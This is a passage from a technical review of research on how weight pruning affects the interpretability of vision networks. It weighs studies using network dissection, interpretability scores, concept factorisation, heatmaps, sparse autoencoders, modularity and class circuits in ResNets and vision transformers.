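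Frankle and Bau dissected the last group of layers in a ResNet, usually called layer4, which is a good place to look for mixing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) introduces an index of how polysemantic single neurons are, and reports significantly higher values in layer4 than in layer3. Applying such an index to Frankle and Bau's dense and pruned networks would test for mixing more directly than counting the units that pass the dissection threshold.

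### Which concepts disappear, and which units keep theirs

For one of the three runs, Frankle and Bau sorted the detected concepts by type. Objects and scenes varied more in number during pruning than simpler concepts did, and were more likely to disappear at extreme pruning levels.

This could be because the network drops rare features first, since any particular object appears in fewer images than a colour or a texture. It could also be because objects and scenes are harder to compute. A colour detector may need only a few connections, while an object detector depends on a long chain of earlier features, any of which pruning might damage. The breakdown comes from a single run and doesn't separate the two explanations.

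A network can also lose rare features while its accuracy stays steady, because a feature that matters for only a few images has little effect on an average over 50,000. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hooker and colleagues in which compressed networks could forget certain examples.

Frankle and Bau also checked whether the same units stayed interpretable. After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units remained interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. Therefore, about 56 percent of the originally interpretable units (0.8 × 0.7) kept their concept.

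The 80 percent overlap is hard to judge without knowing what share of units passed in each network. If three quarters passed in each, two unrelated networks would overlap by 75 percent by chance. The 70 percent agreement is more informative. Nothing in a network's design assigns a concept to a particular channel, so two networks with different random starts should rarely agree on what channel 300 detects, unless a few concepts dominate the layer. The agreement suggests that the early weights and the choice of which weights to keep largely determine what a unit will respond to.

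A reset would then also tend to bring back mixtures that arose by chance from the starting weights. Frankle and Bau do not report a comparison with new random weights, which would test this. Network dissection also labels each unit with only its best-matching concept, so a unit that kept its label might have gained or lost a second concept.

### Average scores in GoogLeNet

Frankle and Bau suggested that a different set-up might change the result. Removing whole channels could make a network less interpretable, because it would have less room for intermediate features. But if the removed channels were never necessary, the same number of interpretable units might survive and make up a larger share of the layer. Ordinary finetuning might preserve the old units better than a reset, or it might prevent the network from learning clearer ones.

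Von Rad and Seuffert studied many of the same questions using GoogLeNet. They compared unstructured pruning, structured pruning and a method they call Connection Sparsity, which kept the units but removed some of their input channels.

They then retrained the surviving weights, typically for 50 passes through the data. Across the resulting networks, the correlation between the pruning rate and the average Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) was 0.092. They describe this as no significant relationship, although they write in their introduction that the MIS suggests pruned networks might become more interpretable.

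Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.092 means that the pruning rate accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the score. A stronger relationship is harder to rule out with fewer networks. With 30 networks, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.44, so a moderate correlation in either direction would still be possible.

The figure also appears to combine all three methods, but crowding predicts different effects for different kinds of pruning. If the score rose with one method and fell with another, the combined correlation could be close to zero. A correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so if light pruning helped and heavy pruning hurt, the two effects could cancel out.

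The same problem arises within each network, because the score is an average over units. If 100 units lost a meaning and 100 others gained one, the average might not change. Structured pruning can also shift the average just by removing units from it. Von Rad and Seuffert report nothing on individual units outside the final layer, so their results can't show whether a unit such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, kept both meanings.

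Connection Sparsity worked remarkably well even when von Rad and Seuffert chose the input channels at random, which was not true of the other two methods. This result suggests that units can recover much of the information they use from whichever inputs are left, perhaps because several channels carry similar information. That would fit the redundancy account of mixing, although accuracy alone can't show that the units respond to the same things as before.

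In the accuracy results, too, the effect of extra training can easily be mistaken for a benefit of pruning. After Connection Sparsity removed 80 percent of all parameters, the retrained network reached 70.5 percent, which was better than the original GoogLeNet. But von Rad and Seuffert also trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more passes through the data, and it reached 72.1 percent, 1.6 points above the heavily pruned network. Only lighter pruning beat this control, and only by 0.2 points, reaching 72.3 percent with 60 percent of the parameters removed. They don't report the control's MIS, so a similar effect of training on interpretability could have gone unnoticed.

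### High scores in networks that no longer work

Von Rad and Seuffert did not retrain the pruned networks that scored well despite an accuracy of 0.1 percent. They explain that a network that mainly separates colours would be nearly useless as a classifier, but an observer could easily predict which images activate its units. Pruning might well produce such units. When a unit loses most of its inputs, its value depends on the few that remain. If a unit that once detected a breed of dog keeps only inputs from detectors of redness, its top images will all be red, and anyone can then predict that the redder of two new images will activate it more.

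This makes the MIS a poor measure of what pruning preserves, because a high score after pruning could reflect outcomes with different implications for superposition. The unit may have kept its feature, in which case nothing need have changed. It may have lost one of two features, and the lost feature may have moved elsewhere or disappeared. Or it may now detect something simpler, in which case the network has replaced a complex feature with a cruder one.

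A flat trend is also hard to interpret. Pruning could crowd more features into each unit, which would lower the score, and also make the features simpler, which would raise it. The average could then stay level even if both changes were large. For the retrained networks, good accuracy rules out the complete collapse seen at 0.1 percent, but not a partial shift towards simpler features in some layers.

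Some evidence suggests that pruning treats simple and complex features differently. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, cite work by Abbasi and colleagues in which pruning identified filters that respond to shape as more important than filters that respond to colour. If structured pruning removed colour channels first, the average MIS might fall because the surviving units detected more complex features, even if none of them had become more polysemantic. To use the score as evidence about polysemanticity, researchers would have to compare units that detect features of similar complexity, in networks of similar accuracy.

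### Blended concepts in a ten-class network

Suwal and colleagues looked at combinations of channels instead of single ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with only ten classes, and removed the smallest weights in stages. After each stage they reset the surviving weights to their original random values and retrained. (Their conclusion calls the pruning "structured", but the method they describe removes individual weights.)

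To see how the network represented a class, they used a method called CRAFT. It takes the images that the network assigns to the class, cuts them into patches, and records a layer's activations for each patch. It then looks for a small set of directions that can rebuild these activations:

A ≈ UW

Each row of A holds the activations for one patch, each row of W is a direction that CRAFT treats as a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch. The entries of U and W cannot be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. Suwal and colleagues extracted ten concepts per class. CRAFT then varies the amount of each concept. A concept's importance is the share of the resulting variation in the network's output that it accounts for.

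Their detailed results are for parachutes:

| Weights removed | Test accuracy | Most important concept | Its importance | Examples of the other concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.15% | Bright canopies against blue sky | 0.495 | Blocks of coloured fabric, sky with suspension lines |
| 10% | 83.08% | Small parachutes in a clear sky | 0.449 | Red and white stripes, cord-like patterns |
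| 20% | 84.31% | Close-ups of canopies | 0.374 | Blue sky, red canopies, people and gear |
| 30% | 85.58% | Yellow canopies with red and white patterns | 0.358 | Water and shoreline, green fabric, text |
| 50% | 84.99% | Red and multicoloured canopies | 0.320 | Sky with parts of parachutes, vehicles, beaches |
| 70% | 83.99% | Suspension lines, stripes and canopies together | 0.363 | Coloured textures, fabric mixed with sky, text |

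Suwal and colleagues judge that the concepts stay coherent up to 20 percent pruning and begin to blend at 30 percent. By 70 percent, most concepts apart from the first are mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy hardly changes across the six networks, and the one pruned by 30 percent is the most accurate.

They suggest that heavy pruning forces the network to compress varied features into fewer activation patterns. Of the four studies, this comes closest to a claim that pruning increases superposition, and the claim has a plausible mechanism. In the pentagon example, deleting the two smallest weights kept all five features but moved some of their directions closer together. Similar changes in a real layer would make the features harder to separate with a method such as CRAFT.

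But CRAFT returned ten concepts for every network because Suwal and colleagues asked for ten, so the results can't show that there were fewer patterns. Blending could even mean that there were more. If a network's parachute patches produce ten distinct patterns, each can have its own concept, but if they produce fifteen, some concepts have to cover more than one. Reporting how well the ten concepts rebuilt the activations at each level would help distinguish these cases, since extra patterns should leave more of the activity unexplained.

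Some of the irrelevant material may come from the images. CRAFT uses the images that a network classifies as parachutes, including its mistakes, which differ between networks. Accuracy is around 84 percent, so a fair number of these images could show something else. A patch from a real parachute image can also contain water, people or equipment that has little to do with the parachute.

The evidence is also thin because Suwal and colleagues compared the concepts by eye, focused on one class, and mention no repeated runs from other random starts. A second dense network with the same accuracy might have concepts that differ from the first's as much as those found after pruning. Until someone checks this, the parachute results are better treated as a reason to investigate blending than as proof of it.

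Even if the blending is real, a ten-class task may make it look more harmless than it is. Parachutes are easy to distinguish from the other nine classes, and a patch of open sky may be almost enough to recognise one. A network can therefore confuse canopies with fabric and still choose the right label. The full ImageNet set, with its many dog breeds, requires finer distinctions, and a network that blended the features needed to make them would probably lose accuracy.

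### Which pixels matter to the network

Cassano and colleagues used full ImageNet to study how pruning affects heatmaps, which mark the pixels most responsible for a network's answer. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. At each step they removed the 20 percent of weights with the lowest magnitudes and retrained the network from its current weights, repeating the original learning-rate schedule. They continued until almost no weights were left.

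To score the heatmaps, they used a dataset called VOC2012, in which people have outlined the objects. The first score is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the outline:

relevance mass accuracy = relevance inside the object / relevance in the whole image

The second, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. Both metrics range from 0 to 1, but the baseline depends on the object's size. A heatmap spread evenly over an image gets a relevance mass accuracy of 0.3 if the object fills 30 percent of the image.

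For the two ResNets, the scores stayed level or rose as pruning reduced accuracy. Cassano and colleagues also looked for "sweet spots", where accuracy and the heatmap scores both improve. They found one for ResNet-18 with 15 percent of the weights removed and one for ResNet-50 with 25.8 percent removed. Pruning in steps of 20 percent would remove 20, 36 and then 49 percent of the weights, so it is unclear which stages these figures refer to.

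A few of these improvements could be due to chance. Pruning goes from zero to nearly 100 percent in around 20 steps, with two scores at each step for each of three heatmap methods. With so many comparisons, some small improvements are likely even if pruning does nothing useful. Cassano and colleagues don't mention any repeated runs, which would show how large the random variation is.

Their other tests give reason for caution too. On an object-finding task that uses the network's features without labels, ResNet-18 did best at 85 percent sparsity, far from its sweet spot for heatmaps. For silhouette recognition, they listed sweet spots for the same network at steps 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14. There is no obvious reason why pruning should help at steps 8 and 10 but not at 9, so this looks more like noise than a series of useful sparsity levels.

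Light pruning also seemed to improve heatmaps in the ten-class ResNet-18. Suwal and colleagues measured how concentrated the maps were using the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same relevance and close to 1 when one pixel has all of it. Concentration peaked when about 10 percent of the weights had been removed with one heatmap method and about 20 percent with the other, then levelled off.

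This roughly agrees with the sweet spot at 15 percent, but the two studies measured different properties. If all the relevance falls on a small patch of sky, the Gini index is high but the relevance mass accuracy is zero. Suwal and colleagues also tested whether the marked pixels mattered, by removing the most relevant ones first and tracking how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy generally fell faster in the pruned networks, with the largest effect at 20 percent pruning for one method and at 50 to 70 percent for the other. They take this to mean that the heatmaps became more faithful, but a pruned network might be more sensitive to missing pixels of any kind. Removing random pixels from the same images would provide a comparison.

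Other studies found harm at higher levels of pruning. Cassano and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and Batmanghelich in which the relevant pixels moved from the object to the background as pruning increased, and a study of the network VGG in which light pruning improved explanations and heavy pruning made them worse. In one of their own examples, they test ResNet-50 on a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, at increasing levels of pruning. The dense network misclassifies it as a sturgeon, and the heatmap highlights the body of the fish. With more pruning, the prediction changes to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon, while the heatmap shifts towards the scales and the pattern of a net. A pruned network may thus still respond to scales after it has lost the ability to distinguish a fish from a lizard.

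Heatmaps, however, provide very little evidence about superposition. A neuron may respond to both cats and cars. In a photograph with a cat but no car, only the cat activates it, so the relevance passing through it can fall entirely on the cat. A neuron that responds only to cats would give the same map. Their maps would differ mainly in photographs containing both a cat and a car, which are rare. Pruning could therefore make neurons more or less polysemantic with little effect on the average heatmap. It could also change the heatmap by altering which features the network uses, even if each feature kept its direction.

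### Do the results conflict?

The studies place the first change at very different levels of pruning.

| Study | Network | What it scored | First reported change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50 | Single units | Decline once less than 16.8% of the weights remain |
| Von Rad and Seuffert | GoogLeNet | Single units, averaged | No clear trend |
| Suwal and colleagues | ResNet-18, ten classes | Combinations of channels | Blending from 30% of weights removed |
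| Cassano and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Heatmaps | Possible gains at 15% and 25.8% removed |

The results differ most between ResNet-50, where the number of interpretable units held steady until about 83 percent of the weights were pruned, and the ten-class ResNet-18, where concepts began to blend at 30 percent pruned. The networks, the datasets and the points to which the researchers reset the weights all differ, and any of these could explain the gap. But both findings could also be true of the same network, because the methods measure different parts of a unit's activity.

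Network dissection uses only the strongest 0.5 percent of a unit's activations, while CRAFT uses all the activations it collects for a class, including the weak ones. Suppose one channel responds to sky and another to water, and after pruning the sky channel still responds most strongly to sky but also responds weakly to water. Network dissection would detect no change, because the response to water is below the threshold. In CRAFT's factorisation, sky and water patches would look more alike, and one concept might cover both.

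Superposition could explain such a pattern. Many neurons in the absolute-value model likewise appeared to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. If pruning increased interference, the added interference could appear first among the weak activations. A test would need to sample images across a unit's whole activation range before and after pruning, instead of comparing only its top images. None of the four studies did this for single units.

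The results of Frankle and Bau agree more closely with those of von Rad and Seuffert, and this agreement carries some weight because the two studies used different networks, measures and retraining methods. Ordinary weight pruning is therefore unlikely to turn most units into clean detectors or unrecognisable ones while accuracy holds. Both measures could still miss smaller changes in how units mix features.

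The clearest prediction from crowding is about removing whole channels, but much less evidence is available on that. Only one of the four studies, von Rad and Seuffert's, removed channels, and an average MIS doesn't measure how many features survived or how much their directions overlapped.

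## Pruned vision transformers on ImageNet

Von Rad and Seuffert trained a finetuned control but reported only its accuracy. Zhang trained one for vision transformers and also scored its interpretability. Two more passes through ImageNet without pruning changed many interpretability measures at least as much as removing 70 percent of the weights did, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons that lack such a control.

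### The models and the control

The main model is DeiT-III, with the older DeiT-B as a second test. DeiT-III has 12 blocks, and the two-layer network in each block has 3,072 hidden neurons. The model keeps one extra vector of 768 numbers, the CLS token, alongside the vectors for the image patches, and computes the class scores from it.

Zhang removed individual weights, mostly with Wanda and in some tests by magnitude, and focused on models with 70 or 90 percent of their weights removed. Every layer kept its width. Zhang then trained most of the pruned models on the ImageNet labels for two passes. Others were trained by distillation to reproduce the dense model's predicted probabilities, without using the labels. The dense model already reproduces its own predictions, so the unchanged dense model is the control for distillation. For recovery with labels, the control is a dense model trained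 on the labels for the same two passes.

The finetuned control is needed to interpret the accuracy figures. DeiT-III drops from 83.7 to 81.5 percent when Wanda removes a tenth of the weights, but the control scores 81.6 percent, so the early loss comes from the finetuning. Accuracy is still 81.6 percent with half the weights removed, then falls to 80.4 percent at 70 percent pruning and 61.5 percent at 90 percent.

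The same problem affected a conclusion about heatmaps in the first version of the study, from March 2026, which had no finetuned control. One test reveals an image's pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and averages the probability of the predicted class as it does so. This average, the insertion score, rose to about 0.70 at 10 percent pruning, and Zhang suggested that light pruning might give modest gains. In the latest version, the dense model scores 0.60 and the finetuned control 0.71, slightly more than the lightly pruned model. Finetuning raised the model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, and a more confident model gets a higher insertion score from the same heatmap. Dividing each score by the model's average confidence makes the difference much smaller, with 0.77 for the dense model and 0.79 for the control.

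To compare measures of neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and heatmaps on one scale, Zhang divided the average change per class or per image by the standard deviation of those changes. On this scale, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70 percent on six of ten measures in DeiT-III and five of ten in DeiT-B. The largest effect by far was on how well DeiT-III's neurons distinguish classes, which finetuning lowered by 3.01 and pruning then raised by 0.65. Finetuning with a tenth of the learning rate still lowered it by 2.29.

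### Single neurons

For each class, Zhang selected the neurons with the largest estimated effect on that class's score. Discriminability is a neuron's AUROC for the class, flipped where necessary so that a neuron that switches off for the class scores as well as one that switches on. Label entropy here measures how a neuron's activity, taken as its strongest response to each image, spreads over the 1,000 classes. The table gives both measures for the last block of DeiT-III, along with the effective number of classes calculated from the entropy.

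| Model | Discriminability | Label entropy (nats) | Effective classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.853 | 3.23 | 25 |
| Finetuned control | 0.773 | 3.40 | 30 |
| Wanda 70%, labels | 0.791 | 3.39 | 30 |
| Magnitude 70%, labels | 0.796 | 3.25 | 26 |
| Wanda 70%, distillation | 0.818 | 3.55 | 35 |
| Wanda 90%, labels | 0.774 | 3.80 | 45 |
| Wanda 90%, distillation | 0.739 | 3.86 | 47 |

Neurons respond to 30 classes in both the Wanda model at 70 percent and the finetuned control, compared with 25 in the dense model, so pruning did not cause the increase. Comparing only the dense and pruned models would wrongly attribute it to pruning. That comparison is even more misleading for discriminability, which is lower in the pruned model than in the dense model but higher than in the control.

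At 70 percent pruning, the result also depends on the recovery and pruning methods. After distillation, neurons respond to more classes than those in the dense model. Wanda with labels makes no difference, and magnitude pruning with labels gives slightly fewer classes than the control. The results also differ for DeiT-B, where pruning lowered discriminability. Any general claim about 70 percent pruning would be hard to defend from these numbers.

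The increase at 90 percent is more convincing because it appears with both kinds of recovery. It could mean that neurons gained meanings, but these models have lost much of their accuracy, and neurons that merely stopped distinguishing dog breeds would also have higher entropy.

The first version measured selectivity with the plain AUROC, which hid some of these changes. If one neuron has an AUROC of 0.9 and another has 0.1, both separate the class well, but their average of 0.5 looks like chance. In the last block, discriminability falls between the dense model and the 70 percent pruned model, but the plain average rises from 0.351 to 0.406, which looks like an improvement.

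### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Zhang trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the CLS token after the last block. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, of which about 128 could be active per image. The latents' average discriminability was 0.687 for the dense model, 0.673 for the finetuned control and 0.661 after 70 percent pruning. A second SAE trained on the dense model also gave 0.687, so variation between SAE training runs doesn't explain the decline.

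A less accurate SAE may find less distinct features, and the SAE explained 99.3 percent of the variation in the dense model's activations, 96.1 percent in the control's and 94.1 percent in the pruned model's. In DeiT-B, finetuning raised the discriminability of SAE entries and pruning lowered it, so even the effect of finetuning isn't consistent across models.

In the first version, Zhang concluded that sparsity does not meaningfully reduce superposition. Discriminability and label entropy can't support this conclusion, because they score the entries one at a time. Zhang does not report the number of features per dimension in either version, so the study doesn't show whether pruning changes superposition.

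The share of entries that are ever active is the closest measure to a count. It was 14.1 percent for the dense model, 24.5 percent for the control and 31.7 percent after pruning, or roughly 3,500, 6,000 and 7,800 entries. The vector has 768 dimensions, so this is 4.5, 7.8 and 10.1 entries per dimension. Taken literally, this would mean that pruning increases superposition and that finetuning increases it by a larger amount.

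I would not read the count literally, because it ignores how often each entry is active and feature splitting can inflate it. It also depends heavily on the training data. When Zhang trained the dense model's SAE on the patch vectors as well, 63 percent of the entries were active instead of 14 percent. The use-weighted count that Bereska and colleagues proposed would account for how often each entry is active, and the SAEs needed for it already exist.

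### Modules in the weights

Pruning had one clear effect that finetuning lacked, which was to make the connections more modular. The neurons divide more cleanly into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

The measure comes from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treat the network as a graph whose edges are the absolute values of the weights, divide it into 12 clusters, and compute the normalised cut:

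n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight of all connections attached to its neurons. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster, so a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

A network with uneven weights will form some clusters by chance, and pruning makes weights very uneven. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. Before pruning, their fully connected networks, trained on handwritten digits, had an average n-cut of 10.02, against 10.17 for shuffled copies. After they pruned 90 percent of the weights, the averages were 8.88 and 9.18, and the gap had doubled. Networks that trained on random images and failed to learn the labels had no such gap, even after pruning.

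Small convolutional networks, by contrast, had a higher n-cut after pruning than their shuffled copies on the same digits, 10.46 against 10.03. Filan and colleagues also found that six ImageNet networks, which they didn't prune, were slightly more modular than their shuffled copies.

Zhang applied the measure to the two-layer network in each block of DeiT-III. On average, it was lower than in the shuffled copies by 0.27 for both the dense model and the finetuned control, by 0.54 after 70 percent pruning and by 1.03 after 90 percent. Divided by the 12 clusters, these gaps mean that the share of connection weight leaving a cluster was about 2 percentage points below chance in the dense model, 4.5 points at 70 percent pruning and 9 points at 90 percent.

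Most of the increase at 70 percent comes from which connections survive. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, the gap was 0.33 at both 10 and 70 percent pruning, so the strengths of those weights contribute about the same amount at both levels. At 90 percent, this gap was 0.48.

Very small clusters may also contribute. Clusters with less than 1 percent of a block's nodes made up 20 percent of all clusters in the dense model and 41 percent after 70 percent pruning, although they never held more than 1.5 percent of the nodes. The n-cut gives every cluster the same weight, so a few nearly disconnected nodes can lower it noticeably. Filan and colleagues retrained some networks in which tiny detached groups had brought the n-cut close to zero. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the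 pruned networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

More modular weights also don't imply less polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can belong to a tight cluster, and both responses may even depend on the same inputs. If the modules corresponded to subject matter, pruning should make related classes rely on more similar parts of the network and unrelated classes on more distinct parts. Zhang found no such change in the class circuits.

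### Finding the circuit for a class

A class circuit is a subset of the network's parts that is enough to decide whether an image belongs to one class. Zhang looked for these circuits among 74,160 nodes in DeiT-III. The nodes include the hidden neurons, the outputs of each sub-layer and the parts of the attention mechanism that move information between patches. The method adapts work by Gao and colleagues on language models trained with sparse weights.

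Each node gets a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally; otherwise its average activation replaces its actual one. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of active nodes)

The task loss is low when the circuit makes the same yes-or-no decision about the class as the full model. The penalty λ removes nodes that contribute too little. Each node is either on or off, so training has no slope to use. The method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead when it updates the numbers. The model's own weights don't change.

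The circuits are trained to match the full model's decision rather than the true label, because a circuit trained on labels can learn to do something the model doesn't. Zhang showed this by training circuits to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class. The circuits did so with 92.9 percent accuracy on new images, using 19 percent of the dense model's nodes.

Circuits from two models are comparable only if they reproduce their models equally well, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller. Zhang therefore ranked the nodes of each trained circuit, removed them starting with the lowest-ranked, and recorded the fidelity at 37 sizes. For each class, Zhang set the target at the highest fidelity that every model's circuit could reach, then compared the smallest circuits that met this target, one from each model.

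Simple agreement is a poor measure of fidelity here. In a test with 50 images of the class and 50 others, a model pruned by 90 percent might say yes to only 30. A circuit that always says no would agree with it 70 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the circuit that always says no, both are 0.7 and κ is 0.

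The last precaution concerns LayerNorm, which divides each vector by its standard deviation. Replacing nodes with their averages makes the vector vary less, so LayerNorm amplifies the remaining signals. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, those signals come out four times as strong as in the full model, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang prevents this with a clamp that divides by the larger of the full model's standard deviation and the current one.

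With these precautions, the average class circuit contained 15.0 percent of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6 to 15.9 percent in the four models pruned with Wanda by 70 or 90 percent. The pruned models' circuits were larger, but only by around 400 to 600 nodes on top of some 11,000. Finetuning explains part of the difference, since the control's circuits were 0.24 percentage points larger than the dense model's. Those of the label-trained 70 percent model were another 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning to 70 percent enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

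### Choices that can reverse the comparison

Other reasonable ways of extracting the circuits give different results. The table shows the percentage of nodes in the distilled models' circuits minus the percentage in the dense model's, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main method, 100 classes | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) |
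| Matching simple agreement, 100 classes | +0.29 (−0.29 to 0.67) | −0.53 (−1.60 to 0.41) |
| Matching simple agreement, with the clamp, 20 classes | +0.77 (0.37 to 1.18) | +0.29 (−2.39 to 1.96) |
| The same without the clamp | −0.18 (−1.01 to 0.60) | −2.32 (−5.69 to 0.56) |
| Removed nodes take their values from another image, 20 classes | +1.09 (0.52 to 1.76) | +0.18 (−1.07 to 1.25) |

Every negative estimate has an interval that includes zero, so the table gives no good evidence that pruning shrinks circuits. The small increase depends on the method, especially at 90 percent.

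The order of the training images had the largest effect. On the same 20 classes, the 90 percent model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when training presented all the images of the class before the others, but only 1.46 points larger when the order was shuffled. Even with the same order, two extractions produced circuits of similar size that shared only some of their nodes, so a circuit's size is more reliable than its list of nodes.

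The latest version includes a test that counts against "representation spreading", Zhang's explanation for the larger circuits in the first version. The idea was that pruned neurons can each do less, so the model distributes its computation over more of them. Spreading would matter for superposition, which also involves features carried by several neurons. In the test, a simple classifier that reads the eight most informative neurons in an early block identifies a class about as well after 70 percent pruning (AUROC 0.880) as in the finetuned control (0.884). Later blocks show no change either.

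Fragility is a more likely explanation, at least for part of the increase. Pruned models lose more accuracy than dense ones when randomly chosen nodes are replaced with averages, so a circuit may need extra nodes just to stay accurate during extraction. Fragility can't explain the whole increase, because models pruned to 70 percent by magnitude and by Wanda were about equally fragile, yet the magnitude-pruned models had larger circuits.

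One can also infer little about a circuit's neurons from its size. Across classes, the change in circuit size from the control to the 70 percent model had a rank correlation of only −0.14 with the change in neuron discriminability, and the interval included zero.

### Restoring deleted weights

This sensitivity to method leaves open whether the circuits correspond to anything in the model. Zhang tested this by using them to repair a pruned model. Zhang first used Wanda to prune DeiT-III to 70 percent sparsity in one shot with no retraining, which left an average accuracy of 70 percent on the 100 classes. For each class, Zhang then restored deleted weights with both ends in the dense model's circuit for that class. The restored weights number about 3 million, or 5 percent of those deleted.

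Accuracy rose to 84 percent. The restored weights undid 93 percent of the damage, measured by the log probability of the correct class. Restoring weights among random nodes undid at most 22 percent.

In a stricter comparison, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 percent of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights in each layer from outside the circuit, with similar pruning scores, undid 8 percent. The circuit's weights did better for each of the 100 classes. The gap was also large with magnitude pruning (81 against 6 percent) and in DeiT-B (79 against 13 percent with Wanda). Restoring weights chosen without a circuit, by a Wanda score computed on images of the class, undid 65 percent.

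This is strong evidence that a dense model's circuit contains the connections a class depends on. The circuits were found in an unpruned model using training images, while the test used new images and a kind of damage that wasn't used to find them. The result is not evidence that the circuits are as small as possible, or that the half-point difference between dense and pruned circuits is real. It also doesn't show that each neuron in a circuit has only one meaning. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could belong to the circuits for both tabby cats and sports cars, and restoring its weights could help with either class.

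### Fewer edges, but not fewer nodes

The first version's main result was that circuits in the 70 percent model had about 2.5 times fewer edges (connections between nodes) than circuits in the dense model. They contained 12.9 percent of the dense model's edges, compared with 32.4 percent for the dense model's own circuits. The share of nodes in a circuit was higher in the 70 percent model, at 41.6 percent compared with 29.0 percent in the dense model.

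These results are compatible because pruning removes edges from every part of the network, including the circuit. Suppose a circuit has four nodes in one layer and four in the next, with all 16 possible edges between them. Removing 70 percent of the edges leaves about five, but the circuit still has eight nodes. A circuit that kept the same nodes would therefore have about 3.3 times fewer edges. The first version found a reduction of only 2.5 times because the pruned circuits had gained nodes. The circuits grew from 32 percent of the network's edges before pruning to 43 percent of the edges that survived it.

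The first version also combined accuracy and compactness in a quality score, which rose from 0.60 to 0.78 with pruning. The formula multiplies a circuit's relative accuracy by the share of nodes left out, but the published scores match a calculation that uses the share of edges left out. If calculated with nodes, as the formula is written, the score would fall from about 0.63 to 0.52.

Much of the growth in nodes may have come from finetuning. The share of nodes had already risen from 29.0 to 36.4 percent when only 10 percent of the weights were removed, and it hardly changed between 10 and 50 percent. In the latest version, which uses a different extraction method and matches fidelity, the difference in node share between dense and pruned circuits shrank from over 12 points to less than one. The edge count still falls sharply. In DeiT-B, pruned circuits have 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights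 than dense ones, but they make up a slightly larger share of the weights left in the model.

Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but pruning alone does not make the remaining weights between polysemantic neurons less ambiguous.

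## Pruning a network down to one meaning of a neuron

Researchers can also use pruning to examine a single neuron. Instead of removing the weights that matter least to the whole network, they keep only the ones the neuron needs to respond to one of its meanings. Zhang's class circuits isolate the parts that recognise one class, whereas the target here is one neuron's activation on one group of images. The procedure has four steps:

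1. Run ImageNet photographs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most.
2. Sort these images into groups, usually by clustering the activations they produce.
3. Find the upstream connections that matter for one group, and set the rest to zero.
4. Compare the neuron's response to that group with its response to the others.

Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and stripes and takes input from three channels. A simple score for each connection is its weight multiplied by the average activation of its input channel.

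| Input channel | Weight | Activation on dog images | Activation on stripe images | Score on dog images | Score on an equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 1.0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.525 |
| Stripes | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.473 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On dog images, the stripes connection scores lowest, even though its weight is nine times that of the brightness connection. Deleting the stripes connection lowers the neuron's response to dogs only from 1.125 to 1.08, but lowers its response to stripes from 1.03 to 0.13.

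### Scoring connections for one neuron

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, apply this idea through all the layers below a neuron. For a neuron with activation f(x) on image x, they look for a pruned network whose activation f′(x) minimises

Σₓ |f(x) − f′(x)|

while keeping no more than a chosen number of connections. They don't retrain, so any circuit they find was already present in the network.

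They prune kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one input channel to one output channel. Trying every combination of kernels would take far too long, so they score each kernel separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. They compare four scores:

- ActGrad averages |a × ∂f/∂a| over the values a that the kernel outputs. The derivative measures how fast the neuron's activation changes with a, so the product estimates how much f would change if a were zero.
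- SNIP averages |w × ∂f/∂w| over the kernel's weights w.
- FORCE repeats SNIP over ten rounds, removing some kernels each time, because a kernel's importance can change once others are gone.
- Magnitude averages |w| and ignores the images.

Hamblin and colleagues first looked for circuits that preserve a neuron's response to images in general. They sampled 60 channels from each of five networks trained on ImageNet and scored the kernels on 2,000 images. The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and all beat weight magnitude. This makes sense, because a large weight may strongly affect other neurons but hardly affect the target.

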